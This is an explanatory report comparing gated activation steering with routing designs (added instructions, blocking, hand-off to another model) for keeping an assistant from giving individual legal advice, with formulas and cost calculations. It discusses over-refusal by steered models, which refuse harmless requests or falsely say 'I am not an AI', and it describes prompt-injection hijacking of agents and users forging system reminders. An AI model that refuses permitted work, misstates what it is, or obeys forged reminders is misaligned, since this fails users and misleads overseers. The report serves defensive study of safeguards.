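# Gated activation steering compared with routing inputs to prompts, classifiers or other models

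## Deciding when to intervene and what to do

Gated activation steering and routing are two ways to change how a language model responds to one kind of request without affecting its other answers. Both use software to recognise those requests. Gated steering then alters the numbers the model computes as it processes the text, so that the same model produces a different answer. Routing instead changes the model's instructions, blocks the request or passes it to another model.

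Suppose a company's customer assistant must not give individual legal advice but must answer everything else normally. A customer who writes "My landlord has kept my deposit, should I sue?" should get a polite refusal and perhaps a suggestion to see a lawyer. Customers who ask what a small claims court is or how to change a delivery address should get an answer. The distinction is subtle because the first two messages both concern the law, but only the first asks for advice on the customer's own case.

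The simplest remedy, which requires no detection, is for the company to write the rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application places before every conversation. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* offers a sample with a list of prohibited topics and a fixed sentence for the model to reply with. The rule is present in every conversation, whether or not the conversation is about legal matters, and its success depends on how well the model follows instructions. A more elaborate method is worth building only if it works better than this one.

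### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from its input and combines the result with that input, so information accumulates from layer to layer, as *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes. These lists are the activations, which many papers call hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each list holds 4,096 numbers. The model predicts the next token from the output of the last layer. One trip through the stack is a forward pass. An answer normally takes one pass per token, and the model adds each new token to the text for the next pass.

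Before the model writes the first word of an answer, it processes the whole input, including the system prompt and the customer's message, in a step called the prefill pass. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, using two further lists for each earlier token, a "key" and a "value". The server stores these lists in the attention cache, or KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. The cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens and the number of layers (Wu 2025, *On representation steering*). Each entry also depends on the text before it, so if the company inserts a sentence into the system prompt halfway through a conversation, the stored entries for everything after that sentence are no longer valid and the model must compute them again.

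### Making a steering vector

Researchers have found that many concepts and behaviours correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. A steering vector is one such direction. The plainest recipe, which *GAPS* (2026) gives, starts from two sets of examples, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that shows its opposite. The developer runs both sets through the model, averages the activations of each at a chosen layer, and subtracts:

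v = average(wanted) − average(unwanted)

During generation the developer adds this vector to the activations h at that layer, multiplied by a strength α:

h ← h + α·v

To make a vector for refusal, Lee and colleagues took 100 ordinary instructions, such as a request to explain dark matter, and attached typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"). Combining the instructions with 100 such openings gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. Their vector is the main axis along which the two groups differ (the first principal component), and it serves the same purpose as a plain difference of averages. Its strength must be chosen carefully, because too much makes the text incoherent and too little has no effect.

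Activation steering leaves the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, unchanged. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) derived vectors from pairs of prompts. An earlier method, the Plug-and-Play Language Model, required a separate classifier and a new round of optimisation for each vector.

A steering vector that is always on affects every answer. In an online demonstration for *CAST*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues added a refusal vector to the open model Hermes 2 Pro and asked it for a short story about a cat. The model replied that it needed more context and was not a chatbot. To limit this, gated steering multiplies the vector by a gate g between 0 and 1, giving the update h ← h + g·α·v. When g is 0, the model runs exactly as it would without steering, so the rule that sets g determines when the vector takes effect.

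### Two kinds of trigger, four kinds of action

The trigger is the part of a system that decides whether an input belongs to the target category. The action is what the system does once the trigger fires.

A text classifier is a separate model that takes the conversation as text and scores it for a category. The AI company Anthropic uses "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models" as classifiers, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), and can run several at once, each checking for one type of harm. For the legal case, a small model that only classifies whether a message asks for advice on the writer's own legal position might be enough.

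A probe takes the activations as its input instead. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect malicious instructions hidden in the emails and web pages that an AI agent processes. The probes use activations from the prefill pass, before the model has written anything. With 256 training examples, a probe on one model scored an AUROC of 0.909 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation) on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were all absent from its training data. The condition vector in gated steering does a similar job by comparing the direction of the activations with a stored direction.

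The probed model need not be the one that answers. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) runs a prompt through a 7-billion-parameter model only as far as layer 21, without generating text, and uses the activations there to choose which model should answer. Dong and colleagues fed other models' transcripts to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, and a probe on its activations did about as well as probes on each model's own. A company that rents a closed model over the internet and cannot get at its activations could therefore probe a small open model alongside it, though it could not steer the closed one.

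Either trigger can in principle set off any of the actions. Blocking is the most familiar action. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first Constitutional Classifiers monitored the text going into and out of the model and blocked harmful content. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* shows customers how to build a similar system, in which a small model screens material from outside tools and the application returns an error if the screen finds planted instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, run with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is producing it.

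Changing the prompt is a milder action. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a possible request for spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt. Anthropic calls this "response steering", although it doesn't edit activations. A probe-like trigger can also add instructions partway through an answer. In the conference talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Bissell (2025) asked a Llama model what drinks go well with pizza. When the answer reached soft drinks, an internal pattern associated with beverages became active, and the program inserted an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola, which the model followed.

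In a hand-off, a different model answers. Claude Fable 5 passes flagged biology requests to the less capable Opus 5, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. Anthropic describes the classifiers there as smaller AI systems but does not state whether any of them uses activations, so this report groups them with text classifiers provisionally. The clearest example of a hand-off using a probe is in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), where the probe identifies questions the model will probably get wrong. If the estimated chance of a correct answer is below a threshold, a stronger model answers instead. On mathematics problems, this matched the stronger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% less cost. Engineers often use "routing" only for this choice between models, as does the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), but here it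 also covers blocking and changing the prompt.

Gated steering almost always uses a trigger based on activations. A text classifier could also switch on a steering vector in a language model, but published examples are hard to find. The closest is *SHIFT* (2026), an image generator that adjusts how strongly it suppresses a chosen concept based on how closely the prompt's wording resembles that concept. But it also uses a classifier on activations to help set the strength.

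| Trigger | Steer | Change the prompt | Block | Hand off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | No language-model example; nearest is *SHIFT*, an image generator | Anthropic: extra instructions on suspected spam or malware | Anthropic: first Constitutional Classifiers | Anthropic: Fable 5 passes biology requests to Opus 5 (type of classifier not fully stated) |
| Probe or other test on activations | Lee and colleagues: refusal of legal questions | Bissell: instruction inserted when drinks come up | OpenAI: unsafe answers stopped during generation | *LLMs Encode Their Failures*: hard problems go to a stronger model |

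### Why each choice needs its own evidence

The best-known success of activation-based detection is Anthropic's newer safeguard, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a heavier classifier. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), finds that probes are about as robust as small fine-tuned text classifiers and add negligible compute. This is good evidence that activations make a useful trigger, but it has no bearing on how well a steered model would have answered, because the safeguard's final action is a refusal.

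Dong and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite hidden instructions and kept the versions that succeeded in hijacking an agent. On Qwen3-8B, the probe still separated these attacks from harmless material almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999, so the information was present in the activations even while the agent did what the attacker wanted. When the probe fires, their system intervenes through text, inserting a short passage of cautionary reasoning at the start of the model's own. On a difficult set of tasks, this reduced the rate of successful attacks on the same model from 47.2% to 2.9%.

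The direction that detects a behaviour is not necessarily the one that changes it. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a defence that uses two probes. The first, on the prompt, gates a steering vector, and the second, on the first few tokens of the answer, halts generation and substitutes a fixed refusal. The second probe turned out to rely on a different part of the activation space from the one that steering changes. Together, the two cut the success rate of attacks that write part of the model's answer for it from 68% to 8% on a Mistral model and from 53% to 0% on a Llama model. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the reduction came from steering.

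Even when they fire correctly on harmful prompts, methods that steer towards refusal often produce monotonous, template-like refusals, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026). Such a refusal would help the customer with the withheld deposit no more than a canned message would, and a canned message is easier to write.

Some experiments test the trigger or the action separately. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) keeps the steering direction, layer and strength fixed and varies only the gate, so any difference in results comes from the trigger. *SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) does roughly the reverse. It applies a separate vector for each category of harm to prompts already sorted by category, which tests the action as if detection were perfect. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu discusses, scores detection and steering separately, and methods that edit activations do worse than simple prompting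 at steering.

Software can also separate the decision to intervene from the choice of intervention. Until February 2026, when it retired the interface, the interpretability company Goodfire let developers set a condition on a model's internal features, such as "whale content above 0.75", and choose whether meeting it would steer the model, abort the answer or run their own code. In *ConceptGuard* (2025), the designer likewise chooses between a fixed refusal and an adjustment to the model's scores for its next token.

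The choices interact, however, because the action determines how much harm a mistaken trigger does. Anthropic's first-stage probe can tolerate many false positives (harmless inputs that it flags) because a flag only leads to a second check. If a flag led directly to a refusal, each false positive would block a customer's harmless request. A trigger with too many false positives for blocking may therefore be adequate for handing inputs to a model that answers nearly as well.

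### Five tests for the legal assistant

The company's first practical concern is delay. A text classifier that must finish before the main model starts adds its running time to every request, whereas a probe runs alongside the main model's own computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports under a millisecond for its probes. The company also pays for the extra computation, on ordinary requests as well as legal ones, and must maintain the trigger and the action when the policy or the model changes. Probes are sensitive to a change of model because the most informative layer can differ. In Dong and colleagues' tests, it was the 2nd of 32 in one model and the 38th of 78 in another.

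The company needs to be able to find out why the assistant refused, and the customer may reasonably expect to know that something intervened. In Bissell's demonstration, the user saw one continuous answer, with no sign that the instructions had changed partway through.

The last test is accuracy, which means measuring both how often the assistant declines to give individual legal advice and how often it answers everything else as well as before. An assistant can score well on the first measure by refusing too much. Lee and colleagues' legal trigger did not fire on the cat story, but it did fire on a request to describe how AI influences liability in medical malpractice cases, a general question that this company would want its assistant to answer.

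## How each design handles a request, step by step

The four designs differ most clearly when one message contains two requests that need different handling. Suppose the customer writes, "My landlord has kept my deposit, should I sue? Also, how do I change my delivery address?" The company wants the assistant to decline the first question and answer the second. Assume that the trigger fires in every design, as it should, so what happens next depends on the action.

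### Gated steering: making the condition vector

The standard example of gated steering is Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It uses a behaviour vector, v, which is the refusal vector made from 10,000 contrasting pairs, and a condition vector, c, which represents a category of request. The developer computes a separate v and c for every layer.

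The recipe is nearly the same for both. The developer runs two contrasting sets of texts through the model and records the activations. For the behaviour vector, the software averages the activations over the refusing or complying opening only. For the condition vector, it averages over every token of the prompt, to represent the request as a whole. It then finds the midpoint of the two sets, subtracts it from every example, and takes the axis along which the examples vary most:

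μ = (H⁺ + H⁻) / 2

c = first principal component of (H⁺ − μ, H⁻ − μ)

H⁺ stands for the activations of examples in the category and H⁻ for those of examples outside it.

For their legal category, Lee and colleagues took 1,300 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to concern law, health, sex, hate speech or crime. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law". They used 700 legal prompts as positive examples and 3,500 prompts from the other four topics and the original instructions as negative examples.

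A vector built from these examples detects law as a subject, which is probably why the trigger in the online demonstration fired on a general question about medical malpractice. The company in the example needs a narrower category, so it would have to build its own two sets, one containing questions like the one about the deposit and the other containing questions like "What is a small claims court?" Lee and colleagues did not try to separate prompts this similar.

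### Gated steering: testing the request

In CAST, the gate in the steering formula is a switch, f, that is either on or off:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

The term proj_c h is the projection of the activation h onto the condition vector, meaning the part of h that lies along c:

proj_c h = ((c · h) / (c · c)) c

The function sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way, regardless of their size. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles:

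sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The switch f is 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the condition vector is c = (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. The deposit question produces the activation h = (3, 4), which has length 5. Its projection onto c is (3, 0), so the similarity is (3×3 + 4×0) / (5×3) = 0.6. This is above the threshold, so the switch turns on. At a later layer, the activation is (2, 1), the behaviour vector is (0, 2) and the strength α is 1.5. The software adds 1.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 3), and the model continues from (2, 4). The delivery question, sent alone, produces (1.4, 4.8), which also has length 5. Its similarity is 0.28, so the switch stays off and the model continues from (2, 1).

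The score measures how closely an activation lines up with the axis of c, but not which way it points along that axis. For example, the activation (−3, 4) leans away from c, but so does its projection, (−3, 0), so the similarity is again 0.6. In practice, Lee and colleagues pass the projection through the tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. They found that this made the behaviour more predictable, but the score still doesn't distinguish between the two directions.

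Perhaps for this reason, the category of interest (here, legal prompts) scores lower than the rest in some layers, and the developer has to reverse the comparison so that the switch turns on below the threshold. The developer therefore has to choose the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. Lee and colleagues find these settings by brute force. Their program runs every training prompt through the model once, records the similarity at each layer, and then tries combinations of settings on the recorded scores. It keeps the combination with the best F1 score, which is high only if the trigger catches most of the category and raises few false alarms. Most of their experiments take under an hour to reproduce, and this search takes up most of that time. They choose the layers and the strength for the behaviour vector by hand.

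The settings do not transfer between models. Useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, the 8-billion-parameter open model in the demonstration, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmfulness condition on Zephyr, another open model. Refusal strengths ranged from 1.1 for Zephyr to 26 for the small model Danube 3. The settings can differ even for the same model and category. To detect legal prompts on Hermes, the paper uses layer 4 and a threshold of 0.021, whereas the demonstration uses layer 7 and 0.038. In *activation_steering*, the code library for the method, Lee records a July 2025 fix to the step that centres the examples and a new default extraction method in August 2025 that comes closer to the published results.

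In the demonstration, Lee and colleagues sent Hermes four ordinary requests and four on legal subjects. The ordinary ones scored between 0.0394 and 0.0416 and the legal ones between 0.0296 and 0.0352, so the threshold of 0.038 separated the two groups, but by small margins. A request for a short story about a dog scored 0.0014 above it. On the larger set of prompts used to choose the threshold, the F1 score was 0.829. If misses and false alarms were equally common, that would mean the trigger missed about 17% of legal prompts and about 17% of the prompts it flagged were on other subjects.

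The software setting for this comparison is "larger", meaning that the threshold is larger than the score. IBM's documentation says the setting determines whether the condition is met "above or below" the threshold, so a developer could easily take "larger" to mean a larger score. With that mistake, the assistant would answer legal questions and refuse everything else. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this reversal deliberately, because a company could build a condition vector for its own line of business and refuse whatever falls outside it.

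### Gated steering: from the test to the answer

The model processes the customer's message in the prefill pass. At layer 7, the software computes the similarity and sets the switch. Steering in the demonstration begins at layer 15, so if the switch is on, the software can add the behaviour vector in the same pass. It does so by default, which affects the answer from its first word. The software then adds the vector in every later pass, once for each new token, without repeating the test.

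Because CAST tests only once, it can miss a request that comes late in a long conversation. By default the software averages the activations over the tokens before comparing them with c. Suppose, in the two-number model, that the deposit question follows ordinary conversation three times its length. The average activation becomes (1.8, 4.6), the similarity falls to 0.36, and the switch stays off, even though the last message is the kind the company wants to catch. IBM's software can compare the last token alone instead, which avoids this dilution but makes the decision depend on a single position. The test also misses cases where an innocent question leads the model into giving advice, because CAST examines the prompt and not the answer.

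The customer sees an ordinary reply in the model's own words, though the wording can be odd. In the demonstration, one steered answer starts "I am not an attorney and I can't provide legal advice", which would suit the company well. Another starts "I am not an AI", which is false. The reply to the malpractice question says that answering is against the model's policy and advises asking someone else. The refusal vector comes from generic openings such as "I'm not qualified for that" and "That's against my guidelines". It pushes the model towards refusing without supplying the company's reason, so the model generates its own.

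With random sampling turned off, Hermes gave the same answers to the four ordinary requests as it gave without steering, as far as the demonstration displays them. Its answers to the four legal requests matched those of a version steered all the time. A gate of this kind only switches between the original model and the steered one for each request, so any damage to ordinary answers comes from false positives.

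Steering adds no instruction to the model's context, so the model has none to quote or weigh. It can read the refusal it has begun to write, and that text influences what follows. The attention cache may also keep some of the effect, because the keys and values stored for steered tokens reflect the added vector in the layers above the point where it was added. If the server reuses those entries for the customer's next message, some of the effect carries over even when steering is off. If the server recomputes them from the text, steering affects the next response only through the words of the refusal.

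CAST cannot treat the two questions in the mixed message differently. Its switch is on or off for the whole answer, and when it is on, the software adds the same vector whether the model is writing about the delivery address or the landlord. Lee and colleagues note that the switch could be more gradual, and later methods vary the steering strength with the input. Weaker steering makes refusal less likely or less firm, but it does not limit refusal to one of the questions.

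CAST allows separate rules for separate categories. A developer can write "if hate speech or legal, then refuse", with each condition tested at its own layer, and can subtract the refusal vector to make the model less likely to refuse requests in a chosen category. Lee and colleagues found that rules that add refusal had a weaker effect when combined with rules that remove it, because the conditions can conflict.

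### What the CAST experiments found

The main experiment covered harmful requests in general. Lee and colleagues built the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired with harmless instructions from Alpaca. They tested seven open models, with 1.8 to 32 billion parameters, on 450 harmful prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and 500 other Alpaca instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

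| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, gated | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
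| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

Steering on every prompt makes most of these models useless. The gate removes nearly all of that damage while keeping most of the extra refusals. For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, a model trained for safety, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without steering.

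The figures also allow a rough estimate of the trigger's own errors. Hermes refused 98.0% of harmful prompts with always-on steering, 83.3% with gated steering and 19.3% with no steering. If the prompts that the trigger missed were typical, it missed about 19% of harmful prompts. The same reasoning suggests that it fired on about 1.5% of harmless prompts. Most of the gated system's failures on Hermes thus come from the trigger rather than the steering.

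However, the harmful and harmless prompts in this test were easy to tell apart because they came from two collections that differ in style as well as harmfulness. A typical harmless prompt was a request to name two countries that use the euro, and the test included no harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous. The harmful training prompts were also variations on SORRY-Bench questions, so they resembled the test prompts. The experiments with the legal and other topics were more demanding in this respect because GPT-4o kept the sentence structure of the originals.

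The refusal count was also generous. An answer counted as a refusal if a small text classifier labelled it a rejection or if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "harm", "illegal" and "consequences". A model that complied with a harmful request but mentioned that the act was illegal would have been counted as refusing. This affects both the steered and unsteered figures, so the improvement is more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

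The more serious gap for a developer choosing between designs is that Lee and colleagues compared CAST with a prompt in only one experiment. In the main experiment, they compared it with the same models unsteered or steered all the time, and with two models trained for safety, Llama 2 Chat 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment with a prompt restricted a model to a single subject. The prompt told the model to answer requests on that subject and refuse all others, and CAST did better on most subjects but not all. Its advantage was larger for subjects that are more distinct from the rest. Restricting a model to hate speech worked better than restricting it to legal opinions, which overlap more with other topics, and this is discouraging for the legal assistant. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow a written rule better.

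Lee and colleagues did not test a text classifier as the trigger, nor did they test a fixed refusal, an inserted instruction or a second model as the action. Their results show that a gate prevents the worst side effect of activation steering, but not that a developer who has a working trigger should use it to steer.

### Changing the prompt

In the second design, when the trigger fires, the application adds text to the model's input. For the legal assistant, the text might be: "The customer may be asking for advice on their own legal position. Do not give it. Suggest a lawyer, and answer any other questions normally." The model then processes the message and the instruction together and generates its answer as usual.

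Anthropic uses this design in its consumer products. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes the standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026. These instructions tell the model that it may receive reminders when a classifier fires on the user's message or some other condition holds. They list six reminders, with names such as "cyber_warning", "ethics_reminder" and "ip_reminder", and also warn the model about text falsely presented as a reminder.

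The application has to choose where to put the added text. Adding it to the end of the newest message takes less computation than adding it to the system prompt, because it leaves the attention cache intact. In long conversations, Anthropic adds a reminder of the model's instructions to the end of the user's message. The same consideration seems to shape the standing prompt. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Willison (2026) observes that the current date, the only part of Claude Fable 5.1's published prompt that changes daily, comes only a few lines from the end, which makes sense for caching.

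Because the reminder goes in the user's message, a user can forge one by typing similar text. Anthropic addresses this in its prompt by telling Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions, and that it should be cautious about tagged text in the user's message that pushes it to act against its values, even if the text claims to come from Anthropic. Claude can therefore recognize any reminder that grants permission as a forgery. A user could still forge a reminder that adds a restriction, but this would mainly affect that user.

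In this design the model can read the intervention, so it can disregard a mistaken trigger. Anthropic, for example, tells Claude to follow the long-conversation reminder if it is relevant and to carry on normally if it isn't. Similarly, if the legal trigger fired on the malpractice question, a model with the instruction above could recognise that nobody was asking about their own case and answer in full. But the model can also wrongly set the instruction aside, or a persistent customer may talk it into doing so, whereas steering gives the customer no instruction to argue with.

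A written instruction also handles the mixed message best, because the model can decline to say whether the customer should sue and then explain how to change the address. The model can also give an answer between full advice and refusal. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, for example, Anthropic instructs the model to respond to legal questions by avoiding confident recommendations, giving the facts the person needs to decide, and mentioning that it is not a lawyer. On the deposit, Claude could explain how such disputes usually proceed without recommending a lawsuit.

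Rules of this kind can draw fine distinctions. According to Willison, the Fable 5.1 prompt forbids reproducing song lyrics and poems but exempts those first published before 1929, and it tells the model to keep declining reworded versions of a request it has already turned down. It also forbids drawing well-known characters. In the prompt's example, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model should decline to draw Sonic and offer an original character, a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison tried the request, the model declined to draw Sonic and offered the axolotl. These rules are present in every conversation, so they don't show what a trigger adds. A gated version would insert the same text only when someone asked for lyrics or a drawing.

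The customer sees a normal answer but not the added instruction, unless the application displays it. The answer may mention the instruction, since it is part of the model's context. If the application keeps the instruction in the stored conversation, the model processes it again on every later turn, including turns about deliveries. If the application removes it after one answer, it is added again only if a follow-up such as "So what would you do in my place?" also sets off the trigger.

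An application can also replace the whole system prompt, for example switching from a general shopping prompt to one written for legal enquiries. This leaves the company more room for detailed guidance, but the model must reprocess the entire conversation, and the new prompt must repeat any instructions from the old one that still apply. If the legal prompt leaves out the delivery instructions, the model will answer the second half of the mixed message less well.

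### Blocking the request or the answer

With blocking, the application decides whether the main model answers. The simplest version checks the request before the model starts. If the trigger fires, the application returns an error or a prewritten message instead of an answer from the model, such as "We can't advise on individual legal matters. A local law centre may be able to help." If the trigger is a probe on the main model's activations, the model has to process the message at least as far as the probed layer, but the application can still stop it before it generates the first word.

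The other version checks the answer while the model writes it. Most chat products stream their answers, showing text as the model produces it. A classifier can score the answer at intervals, or a probe can score the activations for each new token, and the application stops the model when the score passes a threshold. OpenAI's activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 can interrupt an answer in this way. Checking the answer catches problems that aren't in the request. For example, a customer might ask only what a small claims court is, and the model might tell them that they have a good case and should file this week.

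By then some of the text may be on the customer's screen. The application can leave the fragment there, or delete it and show the prepared message. It can also avoid the problem by holding back each stretch of text until the classifier has approved it, but then the reply starts to appear later. The choice matters for legal advice because the harm may lie in a few words. "Yes, you should sue" is complete advice before the explanation begins. By contrast, cutting off detailed instructions for something dangerous halfway may remove most of their value.

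Of the four designs, this one gives the company the most control over the wording. Every blocked customer gets the same text, and the company can have a lawyer approve it. But the text can't respond to the particular message, so the customer who also asked about the delivery address gets no answer to that question and has to guess that asking it separately would work. Blocking a streamed answer can let part of it through. The customer gets the explanation of the delivery address if the model writes it first, but gets neither answer if the model starts with the landlord.

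The model normally receives no information about the block when it happens, and its later input depends on what the application stores. Suppose the customer's next message is "Why not?" If the application stored the prepared message as the assistant's turn, the model treats it as its own earlier reply and can explain it. If the application deleted the whole exchange, the question refers to nothing in the model's input. But if the application keeps the exchange and the trigger checks the entire conversation, the old legal question may set it off again after the customer has moved on to deliveries.

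### Handing the conversation to another model

In a hand-off, when the trigger fires, the application sends the system prompt, the earlier turns and the new message as text to a second model, which writes the answer. The application can't normally pass on the attention cache, because the stored keys and values depend on the weights of the model that computed them. The second model therefore has to process the whole conversation from the beginning, even if the first has already done so.

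The hand-off can happen before the first model writes anything or partway through its answer. If it happens partway through, the application usually has to discard the unfinished text and start again, because otherwise the second model would be continuing from whatever triggered the hand-off. The application must also decide whether the second model answers one message or takes over the rest of the conversation. Returning to the first model after each flagged message keeps the better model on ordinary questions, while staying with the second avoids repeated switching during a long exchange on the same subject.

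The second model processes the earlier answers as though it had written them, unless the application labels them. Its input doesn't explain why it received the conversation unless the application adds an explanation, which combines the hand-off with a prompt change. When the first model resumes, its history also contains an answer it did not write. The customer sees a complete reply, perhaps in a slightly different style or of a different quality, and can be sure that the model changed only if the application announces it.

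The effect of a hand-off depends on the second model. Anthropic passes flagged biology requests from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5, which adds protection because a weaker model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. The same arrangement would be a mistake for the legal assistant, because a weaker general model would still tell the customer whether to sue, and its advice would probably be worse. The company would need a second model that it had trained or instructed to decline individual advice. If an instruction is enough, the company could give it to the first model and skip the hand-off.

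The system hands off either the whole message or none of it, but a suitable second model can still decline the question about the landlord and explain how to change the delivery address in the same reply. An application could also split the message and send each question to a different model, but it would then need one extra step to divide the text correctly and another to join the answers. A false positive does little harm if the second model is nearly as good, but a customer whose harmless question goes to a model built only for legal referrals may get no useful answer.

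## Delay, cost and the price of a false positive, by calculation

Most of the cost difference between the designs comes from how much text each one makes a model process, so arithmetic gives a useful estimate before any measurement. In this example, the company runs its assistant on an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width (the length of each activation) of 4,096. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 16 billion operations in total.

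### Operations per token

A probe on one layer multiplies 4,096 numbers by 4,096 weights and sums the products, which takes about 8,000 operations. If the developer has already multiplied the steering vector by its strength, steering at one layer takes 4,096 additions. A text classifier with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 billion operations, an eighth of the main model's total.

| Component | Formula | Operations per token | Share of main model |
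|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 2 × parameters | 16 billion | 100% |
| Text classifier, 1 billion parameters | 2 × parameters | 2 billion | 12.5% |
| Probe on all 32 layers | 2 × layers × width | 262,144 | 0.0016% |
| Probe on one layer | 2 × width | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| Steering vector at one layer | width | 4,096 | 0.00003% |

The rule of two operations per parameter understates the gap in computation between a probe and the main model because it leaves out attention. Attention takes more operations as the text gets longer, while the probe takes the same number. In this model, attention adds about 524,000 operations per token for every earlier token, so at around 30,000 tokens it takes as many operations as everything else combined.

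The text classifier adds an eighth of the main model's computation only if it processes each token once. If it has no attention cache and rereads the whole conversation at every turn, it processes 55 turns' worth of text (1 + 2 + … + 10) over ten equal turns. Its computation then rises from 12.5% to about 69% of the main model's. A classifier that reads only the newest message needs far less computation, but it misses anything that depends on the earlier conversation.

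A company that rents its models pays list prices instead. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and the larger Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens. Screening a 2,000-token conversation with Haiku therefore costs about 0.02 cents and a 300-token answer from Opus costs 0.6 cents, so the check adds about 3% to the cost of the answer.

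An added instruction takes slightly more computation than a steering vector. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a 20-token question and a 100-token instruction. Its formulas show the instruction multiplying the computation for the prefill pass by about six, then adding about 0.4% to the computation for each token of the answer. Most real prompts are longer than 20 tokens, which makes the relative increase in prefill smaller. If the legal trigger fires on 1% of requests, a 100-token instruction adds an average of one token per request, so saving computation is a poor reason to choose steering over a gated instruction.

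### Putting a cheap check first

A company can cut the cost of a good text classifier by running something cheaper in front of it. Let the first check cost c₁ per request and the second c₂, and let the first send a fraction p of requests on to the second. Then n requests cost n·c₁ for the first check and p·n·c₂ for the second. Dividing by n gives the average cost per request:

C = c₁ + p·c₂

This cascade is cheaper than running the second classifier on everything as long as c₁ is less than (1 − p)·c₂.

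Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives figures for two checks of the formula. An early version of the company's cascade used two text classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting c₂ to 1 gives C = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage makes up 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of that total, which matches the share Anthropic reports.

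The later version replaced the first classifier with a probe, which passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. With c₁ close to zero, C is 0.055, so the formula predicts that the new cascade uses 7.9 times less compute than the old one. Anthropic reports a roughly eightfold reduction.

In the older cascade, most of the cost comes from the first stage, so halving p from 10% to 5% would save only about 12%, and a cheaper first stage would help more. With a probe as the first stage, nearly all the cost comes from p·c₂, so halving p would cut the total nearly in half.

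### Re-reading a long conversation

The largest costs come from losing the attention cache. At December 2026 prices for Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read from the cache and $5 per million to write new text into it. Cached text expires after five minutes without use. If a conversation of 100,000 tokens is already in the cache and the trigger does not fire, the model reads it for 2 cents.

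Now suppose the trigger fires and the application hands the conversation to Opus 4.8, one of the two fallback models that Anthropic permits for Opus 5.5. Anthropic charges $6.25 per million tokens to write to that model's cache, so processing all 100,000 tokens again costs 62.5 cents, about 31 times the price of staying with Opus 5.5.

| What happens to the 100,000 tokens | Price of the input |
|---|---|
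| Opus 5.5 continues with its cache | $0.02 |
| The application appends a 100-token instruction at the end | $0.0205 |
| The application inserts the same instruction at the start | $0.50 |
| Opus 4.8 takes over, with Anthropic's credit | $0.05 |
| Opus 4.8 takes over, without the credit | $0.625 |

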